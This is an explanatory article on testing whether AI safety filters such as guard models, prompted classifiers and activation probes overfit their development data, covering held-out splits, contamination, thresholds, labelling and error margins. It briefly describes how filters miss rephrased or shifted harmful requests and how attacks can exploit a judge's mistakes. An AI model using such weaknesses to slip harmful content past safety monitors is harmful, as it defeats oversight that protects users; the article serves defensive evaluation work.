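# Checking whether a safety filter overfits its development data, using newly sampled held-out harms

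## What does it mean for a safety filter to overfit its development data?

A safety filter, also called a guardrail, is a classifier that labels a user's request or an AI model's answer as harmful or harmless. The surrounding system can then block the text, log it or send it to a human reviewer. Developers build the filter from a limited set of examples, training it on some and using others to choose its settings, instructions or design. All these examples are the filter's development data. A filter overfits when its good score depends on something peculiar to those data, so that it does worse on harmful requests its developers did not have.

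The standard check is a held-out set, test data that played no part in development. A filter's developer may hold out single examples, a whole class of harm, a whole dataset or the written rules themselves. The choice matters a great deal because a filter can do well on unseen examples of fraud while missing a kind of harm that its training never included.

### The main kinds of filter

A fine-tuned guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, is a language model given extra training on texts labelled safe or unsafe. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models receive the safety rules as part of their input, both during training and in use, so an operator can in principle change the rules later without retraining.

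A prompted language model gets no such training. The developer writes an instruction telling a general-purpose model what to look for, and the model judges each text. Development data still influence the filter when the developer uses them to choose the instruction. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested four instructions with one model on indirect prompt injections, which are malicious commands hidden in material such as emails that an AI agent reads. The model caught between 11% and 93% of them, depending on the instruction. With the instruction that caught the most, it also flagged 18.9% of the harmless texts, compared with 1.4% for the one that caught the fewest.

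A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Because the model computes these anyway, a probe needs very little extra computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed nearly as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and passing only the uncertain ones to the prompted model.

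### Policies and scores

A policy is a set of written rules defining what content counts as harmful for a given filter. It usually divides harm into categories, such as fraud or self-harm. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a guard model for text and images. The model's default policy groups 27 categories under 8 broader headings and divides them into more than 80 narrower risk types. Some policies also list permitted content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters whose developers generate labelled training data from a list of both permitted and restricted content, partly to stop the filter from refusing too much.

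Any score has to reflect both sides, since a filter that flags everything catches every harm. Take an invented test with 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful examples that the filter catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Many papers also report precision, the share of flagged examples that are harmful (90 of 135, or 67%), and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.77). Precision and F1 change with the proportion of harmful to harmless examples in the test, even if the filter stays the same.

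False positives often come from words that look dangerous out of context. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of a student who asks how not to "bomb" a test. A filter that reacts only to the word "bomb" will flag the question.

Most probes and many guard models score each text, and the filter flags texts that score above a threshold the developer sets. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so the developer has to decide how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold with a formula that weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The data used to choose the threshold are also development data.

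AUC, which does not depend on a choice of threshold, is the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A filter that sorts at random gets 0.5. A prompted model that returns only a yes or no has no threshold to vary, as Fomin points out, so each instruction gives a single pair of recall and false-positive rate.

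### Three ways to overfit

The crudest way to overfit is to memorise. A filter can classify its training examples correctly because it has stored them, so its score on those examples is little guide to how it will do on others. Developers know not to test on training data, so memorising is mostly a problem when test examples get into the training data unnoticed. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) measured the effect of this leakage on classifiers that detect vulnerabilities in computer code. It added a growing share of the test set to the training data, from 20% up to all of it, and F1 rose almost linearly.

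The leak can happen long before work on the filter begins. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a public base model from Baidu, wrote out 96% of the problems in a standard coding test and their reference solutions, though its input contained neither. Marking those problems wrong lowered its score from 100 to below 4. The study's twenty tests cover subjects like mathematics and code, so its results aren't evidence about harm datasets in particular. But guard models start from pre-trained language models, so a developer could inherit such a leak. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests that contamination caused a large fall in performance on newly written prompts, though the fall alone doesn't establish the cause.

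One partial check is to search the training data for near-copies of test examples. *StepGuard* (2026) did this for a guard model for AI agents, using a numerical similarity score to compare each test example with the training example closest to it in meaning. It found little sign of copied instructions, but some descriptions of the agents' tools overlapped. A model trained without the overlapping material did not perform systematically worse.

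A filter can also overfit to examples it never trained on, if the developer uses them to tune it. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a filter, each with a true recall of 90%, and scores them on 200 harmful examples (the numbers are invented). Chance will typically move each score by about two points either way, and if the versions err independently, the best of them will show a recall of about 95%, though its true recall is still 90%. Real versions of one filter share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

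Kramár and colleagues report something similar. They ran an automated search that generated about 2,500 probe designs and judged each by its error on validation data, the part of the development data set aside for such choices. The winning designs improved less on the test data than their validation scores suggested, and the team believes that much of the early progress came from "climbing randomness". The test data also differed in kind from the validation data, so tuning may not explain the whole shortfall. Even so, a design from the end of the search had a weighted test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the type of probe the search started from.

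Overfitting is hardest to notice when a filter relies on features that correlate with harm in the development data but don't make a text harmful. These may be topic words, turns of phrase or habits of the source dataset. Fomin pooled 18 datasets and trained a simple classifier to identify each text's source from a language model's internal features. It was right 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless texts, so recognising the source is enough to label those texts correctly. A filter could use this shortcut, but the result doesn't show how far filters rely on it. When Fomin removed the 14 most suspicious features from a probe, its AUC barely changed, because other features took their place.

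Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested the reliance more directly. Their probes scored above 98% on held-out examples from the training datasets. The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in those datasets with harmless content while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of the rewritten requests as harmful. When the team had these harmless requests rephrased on two of the datasets, the share that the probes classified correctly rose from 21–37% to 83–100%.

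So the probes relied on phrasing for much of their signal. The exact rates call for some caution, because GPT-4o was instructed to prefer similar-sounding words, which produces odd sentences, and the probes had seen no harmless text like that in training. Wang and colleagues also asked the underlying language models directly whether requests were harmful, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on ordinary harmful and harmless datasets. They report no such result for the rewritten requests, where the comparison would have been most informative.

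### Splitting a fall in recall into two parts

These ways of overfitting leave different traces in a test, and a simple decomposition separates them. It needs the idea of a harm distribution, the process that produces the harmful examples: their categories, sources, wording, length and difficulty, and how often each occurs. Let R_dev be the filter's recall on its development data, R_same its recall on a fresh sample from the same distribution, and R_new its recall on a fresh sample from a different one. A fresh sample is one that the developer collects or generates after freezing the filter. Then

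R_dev − R_new = (R_dev − R_same) + (R_same − R_new)

The left side is the total drop in performance. The first bracket is overfitting in the strict sense, which means the filter does better on the examples that shaped it than on others of the same kind. The second is failure under distribution shift, which means the new examples come from a different process than the development data.

Suppose R_dev is 95%, R_same is 92% and R_new is 70%. Of the 25-point drop from R_dev to R_new, 3 points are strict overfitting and 22 come with the shift. A developer who sees only R_dev and R_new might blame memorised examples and spend weeks removing duplicates, which would recover at most 3 points.

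Memorising and tuning both inflate R_dev, so they show up in the first bracket. Shortcuts such as relying on phrasing or source mostly don't show up there, because a fresh sample from the same distribution contains the same phrasing and the same quirks of the dataset. The shortcut works as well on that sample as before, so R_same stays high and the weakness appears only once the distribution changes. A filter can therefore show almost no strict overfitting and still have learned very little about harm.

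Strict overfitting and failure under shift need different remedies. To address strict overfitting, developers can remove duplicates, gather more examples, compare fewer versions or average each version over several training runs, and take the final score from data they have not yet used. To address failure under shift, they need different data or a different design. For example, one probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short texts caught 90% of short attacks but only 12% of attacks embedded in very long texts. The same type of probe caught 99% of the embedded attacks when it was trained on long texts as well, but training took 22 times the resources. A new design still trained only on short texts caught 97%.

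The decomposition comes from work on image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two benchmarks by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They split the change in error into an adaptivity gap, which corresponds to strict overfitting, a distribution gap, and a third term for sampling error. They call the third term the generalisation gap, but here that name means the score on development-like data minus the score on held-out data. Sampling error matters for filters too, because harm test sets are often small. With 400 harmful examples, a measured recall of 92% has a 95% margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, as large as the strict overfitting in the example above.

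On the larger benchmark, ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Each point of progress on the old test set went with more than a point on the new one, whereas newer models should have gained less and less on the new images if years of tuning against the old set had caused the fall. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the images that human labellers recognised most readily, accuracy was 2 points above the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later corrected a statistical bias in how the new images had been matched to the old, which left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall unexplained.

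R_same is difficult to measure for a filter, since even a faithful repeat of the original procedure may produce a somewhat different distribution. The safest way to get it is to split one collection at random at the start and lock one part away. R_same − R_new can be large because the new examples are harder for any filter, so a large gap does not show that the filter learned the wrong thing. Testers often run a second filter on the new examples for comparison.

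### Why filters are exposed to the problem

Real harmful requests make up a tiny share of ordinary traffic, and someone with the right expertise has to find or write examples and label them. In the work on Gemini, cybersecurity specialists curated the short attacks, while the conversations that become malicious over several turns were synthetic. Small collections are easier to memorise and tune to, and examples written by a few people cover only a few ways of asking for the same thing.

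Synthetic examples fill the gap but introduce a new pattern. *UniGuard* (2026) describes using an uncensored language model to write training material, because an ordinary model might refuse. If one model writes most of the harmful examples and real users write the harmless ones, a filter can score well by telling the two styles apart. Developers can reduce this risk by generating harmless counterparts in the same way. Kramár and colleagues did so with synthetic conversations that resemble the attacks but never become malicious.

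Misuse and policies also change after the developer has frozen the filter. ShieldGemma was trained on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. *RSafe* (2025) shows it passing an unsafe example outside these four categories. A developer can rewrite the policy quickly, but the filter may not follow the new version. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-Guard-3-8B a policy for financial services that differed from the general one it was trained on. Its F1 was 0.65, against 0.77 on a test under the general policy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general-purpose model they paired with it, scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the same two tests.

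## How is a test on held-out harms built?

Most of the work in a test on held-out harms comes before scoring, which takes one run. The developer freezes the filter, decides what has to be new about the test and writes down how to sample the examples. Then people collect the examples, remove any that copy the development data and label the rest.

### Freezing the filter and its threshold

The developer has to freeze everything that can change a verdict: the model's weights, the instruction, the text of the policy, any pre-processing and the threshold. If another company hosts the underlying model, the developer should also record the model's exact version, because an unannounced update can change verdicts.

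It is easy to forget to fix the threshold before the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, reports recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it sets the threshold for that rate using the same harmless texts it then uses for scoring. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. The developers of *GuardNet* (2026) set their detector's threshold at 0.65 using separate data. The best threshold on the new test set was 0.80, with an F1 of 0.714, but they could not have known that beforehand.

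For the detectors it trains, *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tries thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002, keeps the one with the highest F1 on validation data, and applies it unchanged to the test set and to every harder set. A threshold chosen this way suits the mix of harmful and harmless examples in the validation data. A ceiling on the false-positive rate carries over better to real traffic, where that mix may differ. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) chooses the threshold that gives the highest recall with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, set the ceiling at 1% and use one threshold for all 16 of their benchmarks, whereas many published evaluations tune a new one for each dataset. The false-positive rate on new harmless texts may still exceed the ceiling, and any excess is one of the test's findings.

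### Choosing what to hold out

The table lists ways a held-out set can be new, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest. The examples are for a hypothetical filter trained to detect fraud using phishing emails and false invoices.

| What is new | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Another request for a phishing email | The filter did more than memorise or tune to individual texts |
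| Behaviours in a known category | A request for a fake charity appeal | It recognises fraud beyond the schemes in its development data |
| A category | A request to harass a colleague | It carries over to harassment, as these writers express it |
| A dataset or group of authors | Fraud requests from people who had no part in the development data | It does not depend on the habits of the original source |
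| A policy | A bank's rules, which allow phishing drills for staff | It follows these rules where they differ from the ones it learned |

Strong tests combine levels, because passing one shows little beyond what it tested. A filter that catches harassment without having trained on it may still miss requests about weapons. The levels are also only roughly ordered by difficulty, since a new category written by the original writers in their usual phrasing can be easier than a familiar category written by new writers.

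New examples, behaviours, categories and authors all change the texts, whereas a new policy changes the correct label for the same text. A filter can handle one kind of change and fail on the other. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate statistical tests for a change in the inputs and a change in the relationship between inputs and labels.

Holding out a category takes more than deleting everything under one heading. HarmBench, a 2024 collection of harmful behaviours, lists encouraging self-harm under harassment and assisting or encouraging suicide under illegal activities. A developer who held out only the harassment heading would leave closely related material in the training data. One remedy is to search the remaining data for the held-out harm. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), which studies refusals by language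 models rather than a filter, used Claude and Gemini to check 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and the researchers removed the two prompts flagged. The paper calls this a guarantee that its models were never exposed to such content during training, but the guarantee can only cover the narrow training it studied. The underlying models had already been trained on a great deal of text, and the same is true of most guard models.

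The held-out harms must also be of a kind the filter was built to detect. *GuardNet* reports that protectai-v2, a detector of prompt injections, scored an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 examples from JBB-Behaviors. Some of the drop may reflect a difference in task, because JBB-Behaviors consists of ordinary requests, both harmful and harmless, though the paper presents the drop as a complete failure to generalise.

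### HarmBench as an example of a designed split

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build a held-out set into a public safety benchmark. It was designed to compare attacks that make language models misbehave, and the defences against them. The researchers had GPT-4 combine the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Several of them used this summary as a guide to write 510 behaviours, each a specific harmful thing to ask of a model. They removed or changed behaviours that many people would want for good reasons, such as writing encryption functions.

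The team then set aside 100 behaviours for validation and kept 410 for the final test. They sampled from every combination of subject (such as cybercrime or misinformation) and format, then adjusted the numbers by hand. The validation set has 40 standard requests, 20 requests about copyrighted text, 20 with a supporting document and 20 with an image. The subjects in the two sets match only approximately, because the team made the split before they had settled the final list. Developers may tune on the validation set, but not on the test set or on behaviours that mean the same as any in it.

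For a filter, this is a test on new behaviours in known categories. It can reveal that a developer has tuned to the 100 validation behaviours, because the filter will then do worse on the 410 test behaviours. It would miss a weakness that affects both sets equally. The same authors wrote both sets from the same policies, so a filter that depends on their phrasing or recognises harm only in their seven subjects will score about as well on the test as in validation. All 510 behaviours have also been public since 2024, so only developers' honesty keeps the 410 out of newer training sets.

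HarmBench also splits the judge, the classifier that decides whether a model's answer carries out the behaviour. An attack that repeatedly consults the judge can learn to exploit its mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues therefore trained a second judge for use during development, from a different base model and with half of the training data. The final judge made 41 errors against human labels and the development judge made 51, and the two shared 26. The team considered them distinct enough. But on the roughly 600 answers involved, independent judges would share only three or four errors, so an attack that fools the development judge has a good chance of fooling the final one too. (The paper also gives the development judge 88.6% agreement with humans, which doesn't fit 51 errors in 600; that would be 91.5%.)

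Labels can cause the same problem. If one language model labels both the development data and the test, the filter can learn that model's mistakes and be scored as correct for repeating them.

### Writing the sampling rule and finding examples

Before seeing any verdicts, the developer writes down a sampling rule that covers where the examples will come from, how many there will be in each category, what will disqualify an example and who will decide doubtful cases. The rule should also define what result will count as a pass. The developer does this in advance because, once the verdicts are known, nearly every miss will look like an odd example that someone could reasonably exclude. For example, HarmBench's removal of requests with innocent uses is a sound rule when applied in advance, but applying it only to the filter's misses would always raise recall.

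Fresh examples usually come from one of four sources:

| Source | Cost | Realism | Independence from the development data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | High per example | Plausible content, but only a few people's ways of asking | High if the writers have not seen the data |
| A language model | Low | Uncertain, often uniform in style | Low if the same model or instruction produced the training data |
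| User traffic | Cheap to collect, expensive to search | Highest for current users | Partial, since the same traffic may have supplied training data |
| New incidents | Low per case, but few cases | High | High at first, until the cases circulate |

Test prompts written by experts are the most cleanly separated from the development data, if the experts work from the policy and not from sample prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* supplemented its synthetic text with human attacks from an external programme on HackerOne's bug-bounty platform. Its developers also built a library of jailbreak transformations, which they used both to vary the data and to run evaluations. An evaluation that shares such a tool with training is less independent than one run by outsiders.

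Developers can also rewrite old prompts, which takes even less work. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, reworded existing harmful and harmless requests, added persuasive framing and wrapped some in jailbreak text. Because the underlying behaviours stay the same, such a set tests only whether a filter can handle new wording.

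A developer who takes test examples from user traffic has to search the messages the filter didn't flag as well as the ones it did. Otherwise the sample leaves out every harm the filter missed, and recall can't be measured. In an invented example, the filter flags 2,000 of a million messages, and reviewers find that 1,500 of these are harmful. The reviewers then read a random 10,000 of the other 998,000 and find 5 harmful ones. At that rate, the filter missed about 500 harmful messages, which gives a recall of about 75%. Because this estimate depends on only 5 messages, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere between 56% and 90%.

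New incidents make that search unnecessary, because a scam that first appeared after the freeze can't have influenced the filter, although it may closely resemble older ones. But only a handful may turn up in a month, and those that become public are usually ones somebody noticed.

### Removing near-copies

New examples can duplicate old ones, especially when writers draw on well-known prompts. The simplest check is to look for long runs of identical words. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found no run of ten or more words shared between its guard model's training data and its test tasks, and concluded that the model's results reflect generalisation rather than memorisation. The finding doesn't justify that conclusion, because a reworded copy may not share ten consecutive words with the original.

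A more tolerant measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of pieces that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. If two requests contain 80 different short strings between them and share 60, their similarity is 0.75. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method on a language model's training data, with each text broken into all its overlapping seven-character strings and a cut-off of 0.95 between training examples. Because comparing every pair would take too long, a technique called MinHash condenses each set of strings into a short signature, and a second technique retrieves pairs with similar signatures for an exact check. The method can miss paraphrases, translations, and short questions inside long documents.

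To catch paraphrases, developers compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *StepGuard* used this method to check its guard model for agents, and at least 99.7% of the test instructions had a similarity below 0.90 to their nearest training example. But the right cut-off depends on the field. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) notes that texts about computer security resemble each other by default because they share so much terminology. Its team therefore raised the cut-off to 0.8 and had a language model judge whether matched pairs overlapped. A filter for one narrow harm needs the same care, and the similarity among its development examples is a useful reference for choosing the cut-off.

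Near-copies within a test set reduce the evidence it provides, because a filter that recognises one prompt will probably recognise its copies. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, are near-identical to another prompt in the set, at a similarity of 0.95. AdvBench therefore contains much less evidence than its size suggests. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* groups prompts derived from the same original before dividing the data, so that each group stays on one side of the split.

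Removing near-copies also changes what the test measures. Real users repeat old requests, and these are often the easiest to catch, so removing them tends to lower recall. For a test on new examples from the same distribution, recall is worth reporting both with and without near-copies.

### Labelling blind and adding harmless examples

Labellers should see the text and the policy, but not the filter's verdict or the category the writer intended, because suggestions can strongly influence labels. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts who annotated transcripts on their own agreed with a language model's labels 43.9% of the time on average. When they saw the model's suggestions, agreement rose to 71.5%. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found the same tendency among 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, and the model's measured performance rose significantly when the influenced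 labels served as the correct answers. Neither study concerned harmful content, but a labeller who sees that the filter passed a borderline request is likely to lean towards calling it harmless, and the test would then count a miss as a correct answer.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gives a good example of blind labelling. Two of the authors labelled 200 language model answers as safe or unsafe without seeing the automated labels, the model's name or how it had been trained, then resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o-mini, the automatic judge in the rest of the study, matched the final labels on 93% of the answers, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers it had called safe. A developer who let GPT-4o-mini label a test set would lose some harmful examples, quite possibly the subtle ones that a filter also misses.

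The harmless examples need as much planning as the harmful ones. Ordinary messages give the false-positive rate that users will experience. Harmless messages that come from the same sources as the harmful ones, with similar lengths and topics, show whether the filter is reacting to something other than harm. The closest match is a benign twin, a harmless example written to share the topic and vocabulary of a harmful one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* uses both kinds, with 7,504 general texts such as emails and web pages, and separate sets of clean outputs from the tools that AI agents use. Pooling the two kinds would hide any difference between their false-positive rates, because the combined rate would depend mostly on which kind was more numerous.

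### Running the test and reporting it

The filter then scores everything once, and the developer saves every score. If a bug spoils the run, the developer should record what went wrong and what changed. Any other change to the filter after this point turns the test at least partly into development data.

This is easier to enforce when developers cannot access the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an evaluation programme whose datasets are closed to model developers. The programme begins with models that handle images and text in fields such as genomics, not with safety filters. NIST suggests publishing data on a representative subset of tasks so that outsiders can check an evaluation, while keeping the held-out set private.

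The results should give recall and the false-positive rate for each category. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test of guard models against the safety policies of real platforms, found substantial differences between risk categories. An average hides these differences. If a filter catches 95% of 900 fraud requests and 40% of 100 self-harm requests, its overall recall is 89.5%.

It also helps to run a very simple filter on the same examples. If that filter can pass the test using words alone, passing is little evidence that a filter detects harm rather than particular wording. Mishra and colleagues trained a classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a prompt. On their rewritten prompts, it ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard, a published probe-like monitor, in all 15 language models they tested.

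Filters need to be compared at equal false-positive rates, so Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the language model refused. The best type of monitor caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. This comparison is fair, but it sets the threshold on the test data, so it can't replace the result at the frozen threshold.

### Measuring how far the test is from the training data

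A developer may believe that a test set is new when it closely resembles the old data. To check, the developer can train a separate classifier to tell the two sets apart, a method described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). The developer labels each text by the set it came from, shuffles the texts, trains the classifier on one part and measures how well it identifies the source of the rest. If both sets come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, and its AUC will be about 0.50. The developer then repeats the test with two random halves of the training data to see what AUC guessing produces in practice.

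Kumar and colleagues did this in an appendix. Their subject is a way of training language models to refuse harmful requests, so the figures describe prompts for safety training and not a filter's development data. They turned each prompt into an embedding and trained a simple classifier on equal numbers from both sets, using two embedding models in turn:

| Training prompts compared with | AUC, first embedding model | AUC, second embedding model |
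|---|---|---|
| Other training prompts | 0.503 | 0.512 |
| HEx-PHI | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| SorryBench | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 0.995 |

All three test sets are thus almost perfectly distinguishable from the training data. The figures don't show which differences the classifier used. The paper quotes two prompts from AdvBench, both commands, and two from the datasets that the team filtered to make its training set, both questions. If that difference is typical and survived the filtering, a classifier could tell many test prompts from training prompts by separating commands from questions.

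The distance also doesn't predict how hard a test will be. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of methods for detecting such shifts, treats whether a shift exists and whether it does any damage as separate questions. In Kumar and colleagues' results, AdvBench was the furthest from the training data. But after standard safety training, two of their three models gave fewer harmful answers on it than on either of the other sets, while the third gave more.

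Each harm category's share of the training and test prompts was more informative. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together accounted for 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. After standard training, the models answered harmfully 29.7% of the time in these categories and 16.5% in the others. Child sexual abuse was one exception, since it made up 0.9% of the training prompts but the models gave no harmful answers there.

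For a filter, the comparison should use only harmful examples, because a different proportion of harmless ones could be enough for the classifier to separate the datasets. The check is most useful when the AUC is low. An AUC near 0.50 means the classifier cannot distinguish the supposedly new dataset from the development data. If the filter passes on that dataset, the result supports only the weakest claim in the table of levels. An AUC of 0.99 shows that the texts differ somehow, possibly only in length.

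### An example of a test plan

Suppose a company has built a guard model on requests about fraud, self-harm and weapons, and one team of writers produced all the development data. The company now wants to add harassment to the policy that the model reads, and a bank wants to use the filter with its own rules. The plan has five parts:

| Part | What is new | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Examples | 300 harmful and 300 harmless, locked away at random before development began |
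| B | Behaviours | 300 and 300 from the original writers, about acts that the development data do not contain |
| C | Authors | 300 and 300 from outside specialists, on the original three categories |
| D | Category | 300 and 300 from the same specialists, on harassment |
| E | Policy | The texts of part C, labelled again under the bank's rules |

The developer first freezes the model at the setting with the highest recall that keeps false positives at or below 1% on validation data. The specialists receive the policy but no sample prompts. The developer removes near-copies of development examples from the test set. The developer also removes any harassment found in the training data, so the search for it has to happen before the final training run. Two people label each text without seeing the filter's scores, and a third settles disagreements. Another 5,000 ordinary messages are used to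 measure the everyday false-positive rate. The developer also trains a classifier to distinguish each part's harmful examples from the training data, and expects an AUC near 0.50 for part A.

The parts are arranged so that some comparisons change only one thing. C and D have the same authors but different categories, while C and E have the same texts but different rules. Suppose recall is 94% on A, 91% on B, 78% on C and 52% on D. With 300 harmful examples in each part, the gap between A and B could be chance. The 13-point drop from B to C suggests that the change of authors matters, though the specialists may also have chosen harder cases. The 26-point drop from C to D is a fairer estimate of the new category's effect than the 42-point drop from A to D. Harassment may be harder to recognise in general, so the company would run a second filter on both C and D before attributing all 26 points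 to the first filter.

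## How many examples and categories are needed, and how often can the test be reused?

The test plan above gives each part 300 harmful examples. Whether that is enough depends on how small a difference the developer needs to detect and how similar the examples are to each other. It also depends on how often the developer reuses the same set, because seeing the scores can influence the next version of the filter.

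### The margin of error on a measured recall

A different sample of the same kind of harm would give a slightly different recall. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. The developer wants the score on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical distance between that score and the measured one. For a share p measured on n examples, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). If a filter catches 90 of 100 harmful examples, the standard error is 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 84% to 96%.

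The formula breaks down for small samples and for shares close to 0 or 100%. A filter that catches all 100 examples would get a standard error of zero, as though its recall were known exactly. Wilson's method handles these cases better. With z = 1.96, its interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 90 out of 100 this gives 83% to 94%, and for 100 out of 100 it gives 96% to 100%. The interval narrows slowly as the test grows:

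| Harmful examples | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 300 | 270 | 86% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many examples.

When a filter misses none of n examples, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n for its true miss rate. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no misses is (1−q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. A filter with no misses in 300 examples could therefore still have a miss rate of up to about 1%. With 60 examples, the limit is about 5%.

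Comparing two test sets takes more data than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose a filter's true recall is 90% on familiar harms and 85% on new ones. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference statistically significant, the developer needs about 680 harmful examples in each set. With 300 in each, as in the plan above, the chance is about 46%.

Two filters are easier to compare on the same examples, because both tend to catch the easy ones. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the differences on individual questions. Suppose an old filter catches 270 of 300 harmful prompts and a new one catches 279. If the two scores came from separate sets of prompts, the three-point gain would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. If the filters were instead tested on the same prompts and disagreed on only 15, with the new one catching 12 that the old one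 missed and missing 3 that the old one caught, the margin would be 2.5 points, and the gain would be unlikely to be chance.

A prompted language model can add further noise if it gives different verdicts on the same text from one run to the next. The developer can reduce this noise by running each prompt several times and averaging the results. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second run removes a third of the variance, and even unlimited runs remove no more than two thirds. Filters probably gain less, since most verdicts don't change between runs. Repeated runs don't count as new examples. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, notes that most evaluations still appear without error bars.

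### Categories are often the real sample

All of these calculations assume independent examples. Harmful prompts usually come in groups, and a filter that misses one request for help with stalking will probably miss others. If each group has m prompts and r is the correlation between verdicts within a group, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. With 10 categories of 50 prompts and r = 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the 500 prompts are as informative as about 46 independent ones. At a recall of 90%, the margin of error grows from 2.6 to 8.6 percentage points.

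A correlation of 0.2 may sound small, but at an average recall of 90% it means that recall typically varies by about 13 points from one category to another. With such differences, adding prompts to the same categories achieves very little:

| Categories | Prompts in each | Total | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 46 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 179 |

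Ten categories can never be worth more than 10/0.2 = 50 independent prompts, however many prompts the developer writes.

Miller measured the effect on real tests of language models. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a school mathematics test, are 250 problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, a design effect of about 3.5. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, the standard error tripled. Harm tests have similar groups wherever one writer, template or underlying request supplies many prompts.

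Whether to group prompts by category depends on the claim. If a policy has exactly ten categories and the developer wants the filter's average recall on those ten, the differences between them are not sampling error, and 500 prompts count as roughly 500 independent ones. The design effect applies when the ten categories represent a wider range of harms, as in a claim that the filter will work on harms nobody has tested yet.

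A simple way to calculate the margin is to treat each category's recall as one data point. Suppose ten categories have recalls of 98, 96, 95, 94, 93, 92, 90, 88, 84 and 70%. The average is 90% and the standard deviation is 8.1 points. A t-interval, which allows for having only ten values, gives a margin of 5.8 points, more than twice the 2.6 points that 500 independent prompts would give.

The rule of three also works for categories, but the exact formula is better for small numbers. If a filter does well on all of 10 held-out categories, it could still fail on up to 26% of the categories they represent. With 30 successes out of 30, the limit is about 10%. These figures assume a random draw of categories from a complete list of harms, but no such list exists.

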